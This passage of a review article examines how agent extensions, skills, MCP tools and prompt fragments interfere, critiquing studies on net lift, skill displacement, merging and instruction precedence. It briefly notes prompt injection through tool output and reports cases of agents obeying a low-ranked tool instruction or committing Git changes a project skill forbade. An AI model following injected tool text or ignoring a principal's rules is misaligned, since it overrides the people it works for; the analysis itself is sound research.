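- *Competition for the same task.* Three skills all respond to the word "deploy". The model may use all three, use the wrong one, or use one and assume that it covered the others.

Comparing the texts for contradictions would find only the second kind of conflict. The extension's author cannot settle that conflict, because some customers need version 2 and others version 3. The team can settle it by adding "even if a tool recommends version 3" to its own file, but only once somebody notices the problem.

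Mastykarz recommends dealing with overlapping vocabulary by naming the product in the description, as in "configure Contoso Identity PKCE flow". This helps if the model can find out from the project's files or the rest of the conversation that the project uses Contoso, since the request to "set up auth for my app" doesn't mention it.

### Net lift

Even extensions that each help can do worse together. Microsoft measures this with *net lift*:

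net lift = (outcome with all extensions) − (outcome with no extensions)

In the article's illustrative example, extension A adds 15% by itself, B adds 12%, and the two together add only 10%. If the agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without extensions, it solves 65 with A, 62 with B and 60 with both. A developer who compared only the agent with both extensions and the agent with neither would see a gain of ten tasks and keep both, although removing B would gain five more.

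The article compares the combined gain, +10, with the sum of the separate gains, +27. But gains need not add up even when extensions don't interfere with each other. If the 12 tasks that B helps the agent solve are among the 15 that A helps it solve, the best possible total is +15. A result between +15 and +27 may therefore mean only that the extensions help with the same tasks. A result below +15, if the shortfall is too large to be chance, means that adding B made the agent fail tasks it could solve with A. The article also counts a combined gain of +20 as extensions reinforcing each other, although that is less than +27.

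To find the cause of a loss, Mastykarz proposes this procedure:

1. Measure the agent with no extensions, then add them one at a time and measure again after each.
2. If results fall when C joins A and B, test C alone, C with A, and C with B.
3. If C helps alone but does harm alongside A, the two have a pairwise conflict. The remedy is to change what they say.
4. If C does harm whenever the number of extensions passes some threshold, the context window is too full. The remedy is to cut text.

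Tool descriptions can use up space quickly. By the article's estimate, a server with eight tools might add 2,000 tokens, so five such servers would add 10,000 before the user types anything.

Adding A in the third step changes both the wording and the length of the input, so either could cause a loss. A developer could separate the two by replacing A with an unrelated extension of the same length. If the loss remains, length is the likely cause, and if it disappears, the cause is something in A's text. Mastykarz writes that Microsoft has seen a helpful extension become harmful when just one other extension was present, but he gives no figures.

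### A survey of 1,470 servers

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) defines *tool-space interference* as a loss of effectiveness when otherwise reasonable tools or agents are present together. An agent may then take more steps, cost more to run, recover badly from errors or fail.

One example gives the agent Magentic-One a server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent then has three ways to do the same job: the website, typed commands and the new server. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the project) on the website does not switch the branch that typed commands act on. An agent that mixes the methods could edit the wrong version, even though each method works properly.

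The researchers collected MCP servers from two public directories and started each one to see how common the conditions for such trouble are. After they removed duplicates and servers that were empty or would not run, 1,470 remained. They found name collisions among 775 tools. The most common name was "search", which appeared in 32 servers.

Exact name collisions are the easiest kind to catch. Easterbrook and Payne note that model providers reject a request containing two tools with the same name, and Claude Code avoids this by adding a prefix to each tool's name. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) calls collisions "merge errors" because each server's tool list is sound and the ambiguity appears only when software combines the lists. A prefix identifies which tool the software should run, but the model still has to choose between two search tools.

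Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools at a time and suggested fewer than 20. The popular servers for GitHub and for the browser-control program Playwright had 91 and 29 tools. An agent using both would have 120, within the limit but six times the suggested number. Tool results can also take up space needed for other text. The median result was 98 tokens, but 16 tools returned more than 128,000, enough to overflow the context window of some models then in use.

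Microsoft Research did not measure how much any of this harmed an agent, but it cites other studies in which large tool sets lowered performance by up to 85% for some models and overlong responses lowered it by up to 91%. These figures are worst cases from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected newer models to handle large tool sets better.

Later counts seem to differ on how much servers overlap. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found that repeated tool names were the most common fault, with 7,894 cases. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135. Among the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that ran, no two tools by different authors had nearly identical descriptions.

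Both results can be true, because a tool called "search" may look for recipes on one server and court cases on another. A random sample would also miss most matching pairs. If two servers in the registry have the same description, the chance that both are among the 400 sampled is about 1 in 3,650. People also don't install servers at random, so a better measure of the risk is how often one person's installed extensions overlap. Researchers have measured this for skills.

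### When one skill is enough to cause the failure

When an agent with several skills installed gets a bad result, the cause may be a single harmful skill rather than a conflict between skills. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 307 failures caused by individual skills. They kept the task, model and test the same and changed only the skill. In 125 cases, the agent failed with the skill but passed without it or with a similar one. In the other 182, it passed both times, but the skill more than doubled either token use or running time and increased the other.

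| Failures | Mechanism | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed the task (125) | It did a required part wrongly | 46 |
| | It left a required part out | 36 |
| | It put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| | It worked in a different software environment from the test's | 13 |
| | It spent its budget on the skill's procedure | 4 |
| | The skill did not suit the task | 2 |
| The agent passed at a much higher cost (182) | Too much checking, building or exploring | 114 |
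| | The skill's text made each call to the model more expensive | 46 |
| | It had to repair software that the skill led it to use | 22 |

Only two of the 125 outright failures came from applying a skill outside its intended scope. More often, the skill was on topic and the agent treated its examples or defaults as requirements. In one case, the agent was asked to make several settings of a question-answering program adjustable, including the model settings. The skill's example covered the search settings but not the model settings, and the agent left out the model settings.

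These cases can still involve a conflict between the skill and the user's request, as when a task names one folder and the skill leads the agent to use another. But they don't require a second skill, so deleting or correcting one file fixes them. Dong and colleagues searched for failures, so their total of 307 cases does not show how often skills do harm.

### Two skills for the same job

To detect failures caused by combining skills, researchers have to compare how a skill works alone with how it works alongside another. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with public skills in *One Skill Too Many*. They first worked out which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 code repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. Copying whole collections of skills makes this overlap more likely. In projects that had done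 so, 37% of the skills examined overlapped in this way, compared with 19% elsewhere.

In tests of 312 pairs of skills on three Claude models, the agent used a skill in about 70% of runs when it was installed alone and in about 50% when a rival skill was also installed. Adding an unrelated skill lowered use by only 5.9 points, so most of the drop came from the rival's competing purpose rather than from having a second skill installed.

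The agents completed as many tasks as before, but the rate at which they met requirements found only in the first skill fell by 5.6 points. In one example, a project's skill for saving progress notes forbade changing the project's Git history, but when a similar skill was also installed, the agent used that one and committed the work. A test that checked only whether the agent had saved its progress would pass with or without the similar skill installed.

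Much of this loss occurred because the agent never opened the first skill. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) prevented this by putting both files in the system prompt. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, such as two for commit messages (the notes that describe a saved change). Each skill had six rules and a worked example. In each pair, one rule contradicted a rule in the other skill, and three were unrelated to the other skill. For example, one commit skill required a line stating the risk, and the other required a line naming the component.

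Seven models followed 93 to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone and 61 to 62% when a competing skill was also present. Adding an unrelated skill had no effect. In 45 to 78% of outputs, the model followed all three of one skill's independent rules and none of the other's, though it could have followed all six.

The worked examples caused most of the outputs that followed one skill and ignored the other. Each example showed a finished message that did the same, and the models copied it. When both skill files ended with the same example, one that followed both skills, the share of one-sided outputs fell to between 1% and 15% on the six models tested.

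### Too many skills to choose from

Long lists cause trouble even when the right tool or skill has no close rival. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews an experiment that began with sets of skills in which every skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Expanding these sets to 202 skills lowered the overall pass rate by 21 points. An estimated 14 points of the drop came from the selection of skills and 7 from the additional context, though the figure for context was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

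*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which models chose the right skill 92% of the time with 64 skills to choose from, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that agents load fewer skills, or none, as libraries grow, and that hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restores loading.

This complicates the last step of Mastykarz's procedure. A model can have room for every description and still choose badly, so a drop beyond some number of extensions need not mean that the context window is full. In that case, using fewer extensions might help more than shortening each description. A program could pick a short list of skills before the task starts, but *Lost in Implicit Routing* warns that a fixed list may omit a skill the agent needs later.

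### Merging skills

If two skills have to work together, someone can combine them into one file in advance. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, built a program for this. It sorts interactions between instructions into three types and treats each differently:

- A *hard conflict* requires incompatible actions at the same point. The program writes a condition for when each applies or, if their circumstances do not differ, states which has priority.
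- A *soft conflict* is a competition between preferences, such as short code and extensive comments. The program writes one instruction that respects both, and a model checks it against each original.
- *Redundancy* is the same requirement twice. The program keeps the more specific version.

In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the first recommends an add-on library called openpyxl for editing formulas, and the second allows only Python's built-in tools for checking a workbook. These instructions would look contradictory only to someone who overlooked that they apply to different tasks. The merged skill can keep both.

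The program first uses a language model to break each skill into single instructions, labeled by type and by the circumstances in which they apply. It then selects pairs with the same type and overlapping circumstances, much as Mason's filter did, and other pairs with uncertain labels or similar wording. A model classifies these pairs and rechecks its uncertain classifications more skeptically.

Huang and colleagues checked the filter against 300 pairs that people had classified, 60 of them as incompatible. The filter based only on labels missed 24 of the 60, and adding the uncertain and similar pairs recovered 14 of those. Examining every pair found the most conflicts but increased false alarms from 9 to 24. In a separate test, it also reduced the share of original instructions preserved in the merged skill from 90% to 72%, probably because each false alarm led the program to alter an instruction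 that needed no change.

They merged five public skills for each of three sets of tasks:

| | Spreadsheets | Web browsing | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the five skills | 160 | 78 | 108 |
| Possible pairs from different skills | 9,488 | 2,391 | 4,604 |
| Pairs the program examined | 1,800 | 420 | 360 |
| Hard conflicts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soft conflicts | 190 | 37 | 12 |
| Redundant pairs | 10 | 10 | 17 |
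| Gain in tasks solved over a simpler merge | 4.8 points | 4.0 points | 3.8 points |

For the simpler merge, a model rewrote the skills together, criticized the result and revised it. The program found only seven hard conflicts among more than 16,000 possible pairs. Even if it missed some, outright contradictions seem rare among these skills, and competing preferences are far more common.

In a controlled test on short programming problems, the success rate fell from 82% with one skill to 78% with unresolved soft conflicts, 76% with unresolved redundancy and 72% with unresolved hard conflicts. The redundancy result suggests that Mason may have been too quick to rate most overlaps as minor, although the skills in this test were artificial. In another test, raising the number of instructions from 20 to 140 cut the success rate from 71% to 28% when the agent received the skills unmerged, and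 from 83% to 71% when it received them merged.

Razmara and colleagues compared merging with simpler remedies. For one of their pairs of skills, a correct answer can follow ten distinct rules, and an answer that obeys only one skill follows six of them.

| What the models received | Share of the ten rules followed |
|---|---|
| Both skill files | 58–60% |
| Both files and a line saying which has priority | 62–71% |
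| Both files and an order to apply both | 69–78% on five small models, 88–89% on two larger ones |
| One file with both lists of rules, a priority line and no examples | 66–79% on the small models, 86–90% on the larger ones |
| One file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% |

The quality of the merge depended on which model wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labeled all 48 interacting pairs of rules, while the other seven models got between 2 and 39 right. Opus's merged files also ended with a worked example that followed both skills. Such an example accounted for most of the gain over a plain list of rules, but an incorrect one added little or nothing.

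Neither study tested the merged files on the newest models, which may be better at reconciling separate skills on their own. Merged files can also go out of date. When an author corrects one of the original skills, the user keeps the old version until somebody merges the files again.

### The harness as manager

After deregulation, telephone companies needed feature managers that could work without access to competitors' code. An AI agent's harness is in a better position to manage conflicts because it receives the text of every skill and tool description, and every tool call passes through it.

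Yan and colleagues used this position to stop one skill from displacing another. They added a small program to Claude Code that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the rival skill and directed it to the original. The agent switched in 96% of cases, and across all runs it met 9.1 percentage points more of the requirements found only in the original. Marples and Magill's manager had to undo whatever the features had done during a trial. Yan and colleagues' program usually had nothing to undo, because in the main experiment 97% of the runs that opened the rival first had not yet changed any file.

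Blocking a skill discards all its rules, even those that cause no conflict, while merging can keep them. The blocking program also worked only because the researchers had specified which skill should take precedence. A harness cannot determine this from the two files, and agent developers have handled it differently. If a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, Claude Code gives precedence to the personal one, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI give precedence to the project one, and Codex lists both.

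A team whose members use different agents can therefore get different results from the same files. Suppose the project's skill for saving notes forbids commits, and one member has a personal skill of the same name that makes commits. Gemini CLI would apply the project's ban, while Claude Code would list only the personal skill. Even when only the personal skill is listed, the outcome is uncertain, because the models in Yan and colleagues' tests still read the overridden project files in 29% of runs.

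Yan and colleagues suggest letting a project declare which of its skills must take precedence. That would suit a team that wants to protect its Git history, but it would also let any project's author override habits that a programmer has deliberately set up for all her work.

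## Interference without any contradiction

The skills that Yan and colleagues tested displaced each other because they did the same job. Developers also report that editing one prompt fragment can change how an agent does another task, even when nothing in the edited text conflicts with the instructions for that task. Lin and Liu (2026) tried to measure this in an agent already in use in *Instruction Bleed*.

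### Why a heading is not a boundary

In ordinary software, one function cannot change another function's private variables. Nothing comparable separates prompt fragments. A language model processes text through *attention*: at each point, it draws information from the tokens so far, in proportions that it calculates afresh. If s_j is the model's relevance score for token j, that token's share is

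share of token j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_n)]

The sum covers every token so far, whichever fragment it came from, so adding a fragment changes the shares of all the other tokens at least slightly. A heading such as "Persona" only adds a few more tokens to the sum. Training can teach a model to take headings into account and to give irrelevant text a share close to zero, but the formula never makes a share exactly zero.

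This means developers cannot assume that fragments don't interfere, though Lin and Liu accept that it does not prove they do. Lin and Liu ask whether model providers could process fragments separately and restrict attention between them. That would create a real boundary, but it could block interactions developers want, such as applying a general rule to every tool.

### A chef among the job types

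The agent in the experiment, career-ops, rates job advertisements for someone looking for work. Its instructions are spread over 18 text files and a CLAUDE.md file. One of its ratings, from 1 to 5, measures how well the user's CV matches the job.

Lin and Liu call the effect they were looking for "compositional behavioral leakage", which is a form of interference. Let s(x; M) be the score for advertisement x when the prompt consists of the fragments M. Let M′ be the same fragments after an edit that should not affect this score. The shift is

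Δ = average over all x of [s(x; M′) − s(x; M)]

In the study, a shift counts as leakage if its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. The comparison is paired, meaning that each advertisement gets a score under both prompts, so it does not matter that some jobs suit the candidate better than others.

They compared the original prompt with three edited versions:

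- *Volume.* They added a 200-line fragment on evaluating recipes.
- *Content.* The agent has a table of job types with keywords for recognizing each one. They added a "Professional Chef" type and a note on evaluating culinary work.
- *Form.* They changed heading levels, emoji markers and the order of sections in other fragments, but not the meaning.

None of the 12 advertisements was related to cooking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each one three times under each of the four prompts, for a total of 144 trials.

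| Prompt | Mean score | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.72 | | |
| Volume | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Content | 2.89 | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Form | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the chef entry produced a shift whose interval excludes zero. The shift was about a sixth of a point, and the agent's recommendation did not change for any job. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.63, calculated as the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across advertisements, so it measures the shift's consistency rather than its size.

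Lin and Liu argue that such shifts matter because an agent makes thousands of decisions and ordinary tests check only the final recommendation. Only eight of the 12 scores rose, so an edit like this could reorder jobs with similar scores.

### How much twelve advertisements can show

The published averages are all consistent with whole-number scores. The 36 trials with the original prompt would total 98 points, and the trials with the chef entry would total 104. If the agent scored in whole points, only one pattern matches the reported average, the reported d and the eight increases. In that pattern, eight advertisements each gained one point across their three trials, two each lost one point, and two did not change.

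That is weak evidence. Lin and Liu calculated their interval by bootstrap, resampling the 12 observed shifts thousands of times. With so few items, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The standard small-sample formula gives roughly 0.00 to 0.34, which puts zero at the edge of the interval.

They also announced a second check, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test corrected for testing three edits, but report no results for it. Applied to the pattern above, the test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect) between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on how it handles ties. The correction triples that value. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the check would not have confirmed the result.

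Lin and Liu take the other two intervals as evidence against an effect of volume or form. But the interval for form extends to −0.25, so the experiment could have missed an effect larger than that of the chef entry.

The edited text was also probably related to the score. Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their main measure because it is the one "most directly downstream" of the table they edited. The agent uses that table to decide what type of job it is looking at, so a new row could affect the decision even if no job is for a chef. The recipe fragment added far more irrelevant text about food, yet the score barely moved. The chef entry may therefore have mattered because of its position in a table that the scoring depends on.

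Nobody intended the chef entry to change the scores of other jobs, so this is still interference. But an engineer could anticipate it by tracing which fragments feed which decisions, as with telephone features that share a signal or a line. Lin and Liu claim more broadly that being in the same input is enough for fragments to interfere, which would be a new cause beyond Zave's eight. Putting the chef text in a file that the scoring does not use would test that claim. Their own prediction, that an edit should most affect scores related to it in meaning, would not test it, because both explanations predict this.

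### All 32 combinations of five fragments

Lin and Liu made one edit at a time. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five fragments. (This is Ming Liu of Amazon, not Lin's co-author Yifan Liu.) Each fragment is a labeled block in the system prompt:

- *planning*, which asks the model to break the task into smaller goals;
- *tool use*, which describes the available tools and how to submit an answer;
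- *memory*, which keeps notes from one step to the next;
- *structured reasoning*, which asks for step-by-step reasoning in a set format;
- *reflection*, which asks the model to evaluate its work after each step.

Asking an agent to plan does not contradict asking it to check its work, so a developer might reasonably include all five requests. An experiment that tests all 2^5 = 32 combinations is called a *full factorial*.

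Liu used 100 questions from each of two tests, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, scored by the share of correct answers. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Model and test | Tool use alone | Best combination | All five |
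|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA, average of ten runs | 0.233 | Tool use alone | 0.177 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43, with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.24 |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441, with tool use and reflection | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA, eight combinations | 0.396 | No clear winner | 0.398 |

On the smallest model, the four additional fragments made the agent worse at HotpotQA. On the larger Llama, some of them helped. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu reports that everything from one fragment to five scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the gap had vanished. (Liu also reports that adding memory to one combination on Haiku lowered its score by 5%, which cannot be right if all the scores lie in that range.)

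### Picking the best of 31

Liu emphasizes that in every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the full set of five fragments. This would usually happen even if the fragments made no difference. If all 32 combinations were equally good, the full set would come first by luck only one time in 32.

Chance also exaggerates the winner's lead. Suppose every combination would solve 24% of GSM8K problems in the long run. On 100 problems, a score would typically differ from that rate by about 4 points, and the highest of 31 independent scores would average about 33%. The actual winner reached 43%, so luck probably does not explain its whole lead over the full set, but the true difference is likely to be smaller than 19 points. Liu's p-value of 0.010 for this comparison does not account for picking the winner from 31 combinations. Multiplying it by 31 to correct for this gives 0.31, although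 that correction is too severe when the combinations share fragments and problems.

The remedy is to retest the winner on new data. Liu did this only for Llama 8B on HotpotQA, repeating 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a run). Tool use alone beat the full set in eight of the ten runs, with a p-value of 0.023. Those ten runs include the one in which tool use first came out on top. Without it, the p-value is 0.046.

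The repeated runs also show how much a single run can depend on luck. In the first run, tool use alone scored 0.284 and tool use with memory scored 0.180, but over ten runs they averaged 0.233 and 0.227. Liu reports ten-run averages for ten larger combinations that include tool use. All ten are lower than the average for tool use alone, but four are too close to tell apart from it. On this model, tool use alone did better than all five fragments together, but not clearly better than tool use with memory.

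The loss could come from the length of the extra text rather than its meaning. To check, Liu replaced the fragments with meaningless text of the same length. These prompts scored 0.031 and 0.024, about the same as prompts without the tool fragment. The padding had probably replaced the tool instructions too, so this test can't show whether length caused the loss. A better test would keep the tool fragment and add padding to it.

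### Do the effects simply add up?

A lower score with five fragments does not show that the fragments affect one another. One of them may simply be bad. Separating the two cases takes the comparison that was missing from Anthropic's account of its length limit. If S is the score with neither of two fragments, S_A and S_B the scores with one of them, and S_AB the score with both, the interaction is

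I = S_AB − S_A − S_B + S

If I is zero, the effects are *additive*, and testing the fragments separately predicts the result of combining them.

Liu fitted two formulas to the 32 HotpotQA scores. The additive formula adds a fixed amount for each fragment to a starting score, and the pairwise formula also adds an amount for each of the ten pairs. The additive formula explained 91.6% of the variation and the pairwise formula 93.7%. But when Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the additive formula did better, reaching 0.872 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.748 for the pairwise formula. Liu concludes that the interference is "primarily additive" and that developers can assess each fragment independently.

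This is difficult to reconcile with Liu's report that some fragments change from harmful to helpful. In the first run, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.067, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by 0.094. A fragment that always changed the score by the same amount could not produce both results, and Liu warns elsewhere that a fragment's value depends on what is already in the prompt.

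The additive formula's success is less informative than it looks because it comes mostly from the tool fragment. Combinations with that fragment averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043, partly because it explains how to submit an answer. This difference alone accounts for 86% of the variation. A formula based only on whether the tool fragment is present would score about 0.84 on the leave-one-out test, so the other four amounts add only 0.03 to the score.

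The pairwise formula also had too little data. In a balanced experiment with 32 scores, leaving one out multiplies the unexplained share of the variation by 1/(1 − k/32)², where k is the number of amounts the formula has to estimate:

| Formula | k | Unexplained | Multiplier | Unexplained when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 8.4% | 1.5 | 12.7% |
| Pairwise | 16 | 6.3% | 4 | 25.2% |

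To win, the pairwise formula would have had to leave only about 3% unexplained. Its failure shows that 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten interactions, but it does not rule out that interactions exist.

The evidence for the changes of sign is also weak. The combination that structured reasoning seemed to improve scored 0.254 in the first run but averaged 0.170 over ten, and Liu gives no ten-run average for the same combination without structured reasoning. A smaller effect remained over ten runs, where reflection lowered the score by 0.040 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.005 when structured reasoning was also present. That makes I = 0.045, which Liu does not test and which is near the limit of what chance could produce.

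A larger experiment, in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026), gives clearer evidence. It tested two small open models on 8,192 versions of a prompt ending in "3+2=", with different instructions and correct or incorrect examples. The separate effects of these components explained 72% of the variation in performance for one model and 76% for the other. Adding interactions among the examples raised these figures to as much as 86% and 80%, so the interactions were real but smaller than the separate effects. Liu cites the 72% and 76% figures as if they already included interactions. Incorrect examples did harm individually, but two together often did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

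Averages can also hide interactions that matter on particular tasks. Liu examined 19 questions that the agent answered well with tool use alone and badly with all five fragments. On 13 of them, only some fragments hurt performance when added to tool use, and the harmful ones differed from question to question.

### Tests on newer models

Lin and Liu call for replications on other models. The closest later experiments varied different things and give little support to the idea that unrelated text does harm just by being present. On Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Yan and colleagues found that installing an unrelated skill changed the rate at which the agent met the original skill's main requirements by only 0.2 percentage points. But in most of those runs, the model saw only a short description of the unrelated skill. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) classified 92 of 98 skills as making no detectable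 difference and two as harmful. It attributes the harm to broad skills used for narrow tasks, where most of the text is irrelevant.

There is stronger evidence that fragments can interact, but the effect varies with the model. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. On GPT-4o-mini, one combination of a format, an expert persona and moderate urgency scored 12.2 points lower than the separate effects predicted. Both sizes of the newer GPT-4.1 resisted the effect, which suggests that training matters more than size.

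Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested GPT-5.4 agents whose harnesses had been rewritten automatically to raise their scores. They split each set of changes into two parts and tested the parts separately and together on 97 banking tasks. The interaction, meaning the gain from both parts together minus the sum of their separate gains, was indistinguishable from zero in two of four cases and clearly negative in the other two, at −6.3 and −6.6 points. One agent completed 27.4% of tasks without the changes, 34.4% with the first part, 32.0% with the second and 32.6% with both. If the separate gains had added up, it would have completed 39.0%. As with Microsoft's net lift, the two parts may simply have helped with the same tasks, since the agent scored only slightly lower with both than with the better part alone.

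A coding agent in the same study showed the opposite. Its success rate fell from 69.9% to 69.1% with one part and 68.0% with the other, but rose to 72.6% with both. A developer who tested each part separately would have rejected both. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this interaction.

A full set of additions can also do well even if some of them are harmful individually. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added features such as planning, skills and helper agents to a simple coding harness. Context compression and general-purpose helpers each lowered the score when added alone. All the additions together raised it from 42.9 to 50.3 on Qwen3.7-Max and from 45.1 to 51.4 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than any single addition did. This counts against a general rule that simpler agents are better. The full set might have scored higher still without the two harmful additions,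 but the paper did not test this.

### Additive effects and telephone failures

The comparison with telephone features is weaker if effects are purely additive. Call waiting and call forwarding each work alone and fail only when combined. In Liu's main experiment, planning lowered the score on average across all the combinations it could be added to. Planning is therefore more like a badly designed telephone feature, which engineers can find by testing it alone.

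Additive effects can still cause failures that appear only in combination, because what matters to users is often whether the agent follows a rule, not a score on a scale. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found that the effects of irrelevant wording mostly add up when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, and each of two fragments adds 2 to the log-odds:

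| Fragments present | Log-odds | Runs in which the agent breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.9 | 2% |
| One | −1.9 | 13% |
| Both | +0.1 | 53% |

The interaction is exactly zero in log-odds, but in percentage terms each fragment alone adds 11 points to the rate of rule-breaking and the two together add 51. If the developer requires the agent to keep the rule in at least 80% of runs, each fragment passes when tested alone but the combination fails. This would count as a feature interaction under the telephone engineers' formal test, while a formula fitted to the log-odds would show none.

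## Which instruction wins: controlled experiments

AI companies train their models to choose between contradictory instructions based on where each one comes from. Eric Wallace and five co-authors proposed the best-known scheme, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks tool output below both the system message and the user's message. This also helps against prompt injection, because text from a web page normally reaches the model as tool output.

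The hierarchy ranks messages, not individual instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that two instructions with the same role have equal priority, and that models learn only a few roles in training. An agent can easily have more sources of instructions than roles. In Claude Code, the organization's CLAUDE.md, the team's CLAUDE.md, a programmer's private notes and her request all arrive in the user role. If the team's file requires tabs and her notes require spaces, the hierarchy cannot resolve the conflict. It also cannot resolve a conflict between two fragments of the same system prompt.

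### Rules for instruction files

The makers of coding agents publish rules for some of these cases, and the rules differ between companies. The orders of precedence below come from OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Cursor's *Rules*, and documentation by Anthropic and GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot.

| Product | Which instructions take precedence |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | No general rule. The files load in the order organization, user, project, private notes |
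| Codex | The file closest to the current folder, because it comes last |
| Cursor | Team rules, then project rules, then the user's. Among AGENTS.md files in nested folders, the more specific one |
| Copilot on GitHub's website | Personal instructions, then the project's, then the organization's |
| Copilot CLI | No general rule |

GitHub's examples include an organization that wants replies in Spanish and a person who wants them in Portuguese. On GitHub's website, the personal preference takes precedence, while in Cursor the team's rule would. In Codex, a Spanish rule in the project's file would override a Portuguese rule in the programmer's home folder. In Claude Code, neither result is guaranteed. Either order can make sense, because the language of a chat reply matters mainly to its reader, while a security rule should bind everyone. But each order applies to both kinds of rule.

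Precedence rules also change. In September 2025, Anthropic gave precedence to files "higher in the hierarchy", with the organization's at the top. By April 2026, it favored more specific locations, and the July version of the page listed only the loading order. Microsoft's pages on Copilot in the code editor VS Code also differ. *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files*, a training page, listed a fixed five-step order in March 2026. *Use custom instructions in VS Code* now warns against relying on any universal order, because each harness combines files differently.

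In most of these cases, the harness sends all the applicable files to the model and does not enforce the order. But if a folder contains a file called AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads it instead of the AGENTS.md beside it, so the text of AGENTS.md never reaches the model. Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, by default 32 KiB (roughly 32,000 characters). Because it adds general files first, a long one can keep out the specific file that should have overridden it.

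### Five styles for one name

A system prompt normally comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so any of the three could explain why a model obeys or ignores it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces WhoWins, a benchmark that separates these factors by keeping the words of each instruction fixed and varying its position, its role and the label above it.

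WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that can't all be satisfied in one reply. The tasks involve choosing a tool, choosing where to write a file, formatting output, ordering three steps, or deciding whether to carry out a restricted action. A program scores the replies, so no model has to judge them.

In one scenario, the agent has to write data about accounts for another program to read. Five sources each require a different way of writing the names of the data fields:

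| Source | Role | Required style | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | System | PascalCase | AccountId |
| User | User | kebab-case | account-id |
| Tool result | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved memory note | User | snake_case | account_id |

The task came between the tool result and the memory note. Under the instruction hierarchy, one of the two system instructions should win, although the hierarchy does not determine which. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead called the tool again and used the style in the tool result, the lowest-ranking source. The second call returned the same instruction, so it was the last one the model received before answering. Its position might therefore explain the result, but so might the role or the label, and one trial is not enough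 to tell which.

Laddha and colleagues ran the scenarios on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 setups and almost 1.9 million replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are shares of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

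### Position within and between messages

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two lines in one message wins | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The first of the same two lines wins when each has its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| The operator's line, sent first in the system message, beats a later line from the user, a tool or memory | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

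The first two rows use the same pair of instructions, the user's line and the memory note. When both were in one message, the first instruction won in every setup. When each had its own message, the first instruction's share fell by 20 to 61 points, and the later instruction won in 16 of the 26 setups. A benchmark that always puts both instructions in one message would therefore misrepresent how an agent handles instructions that arrive separately.

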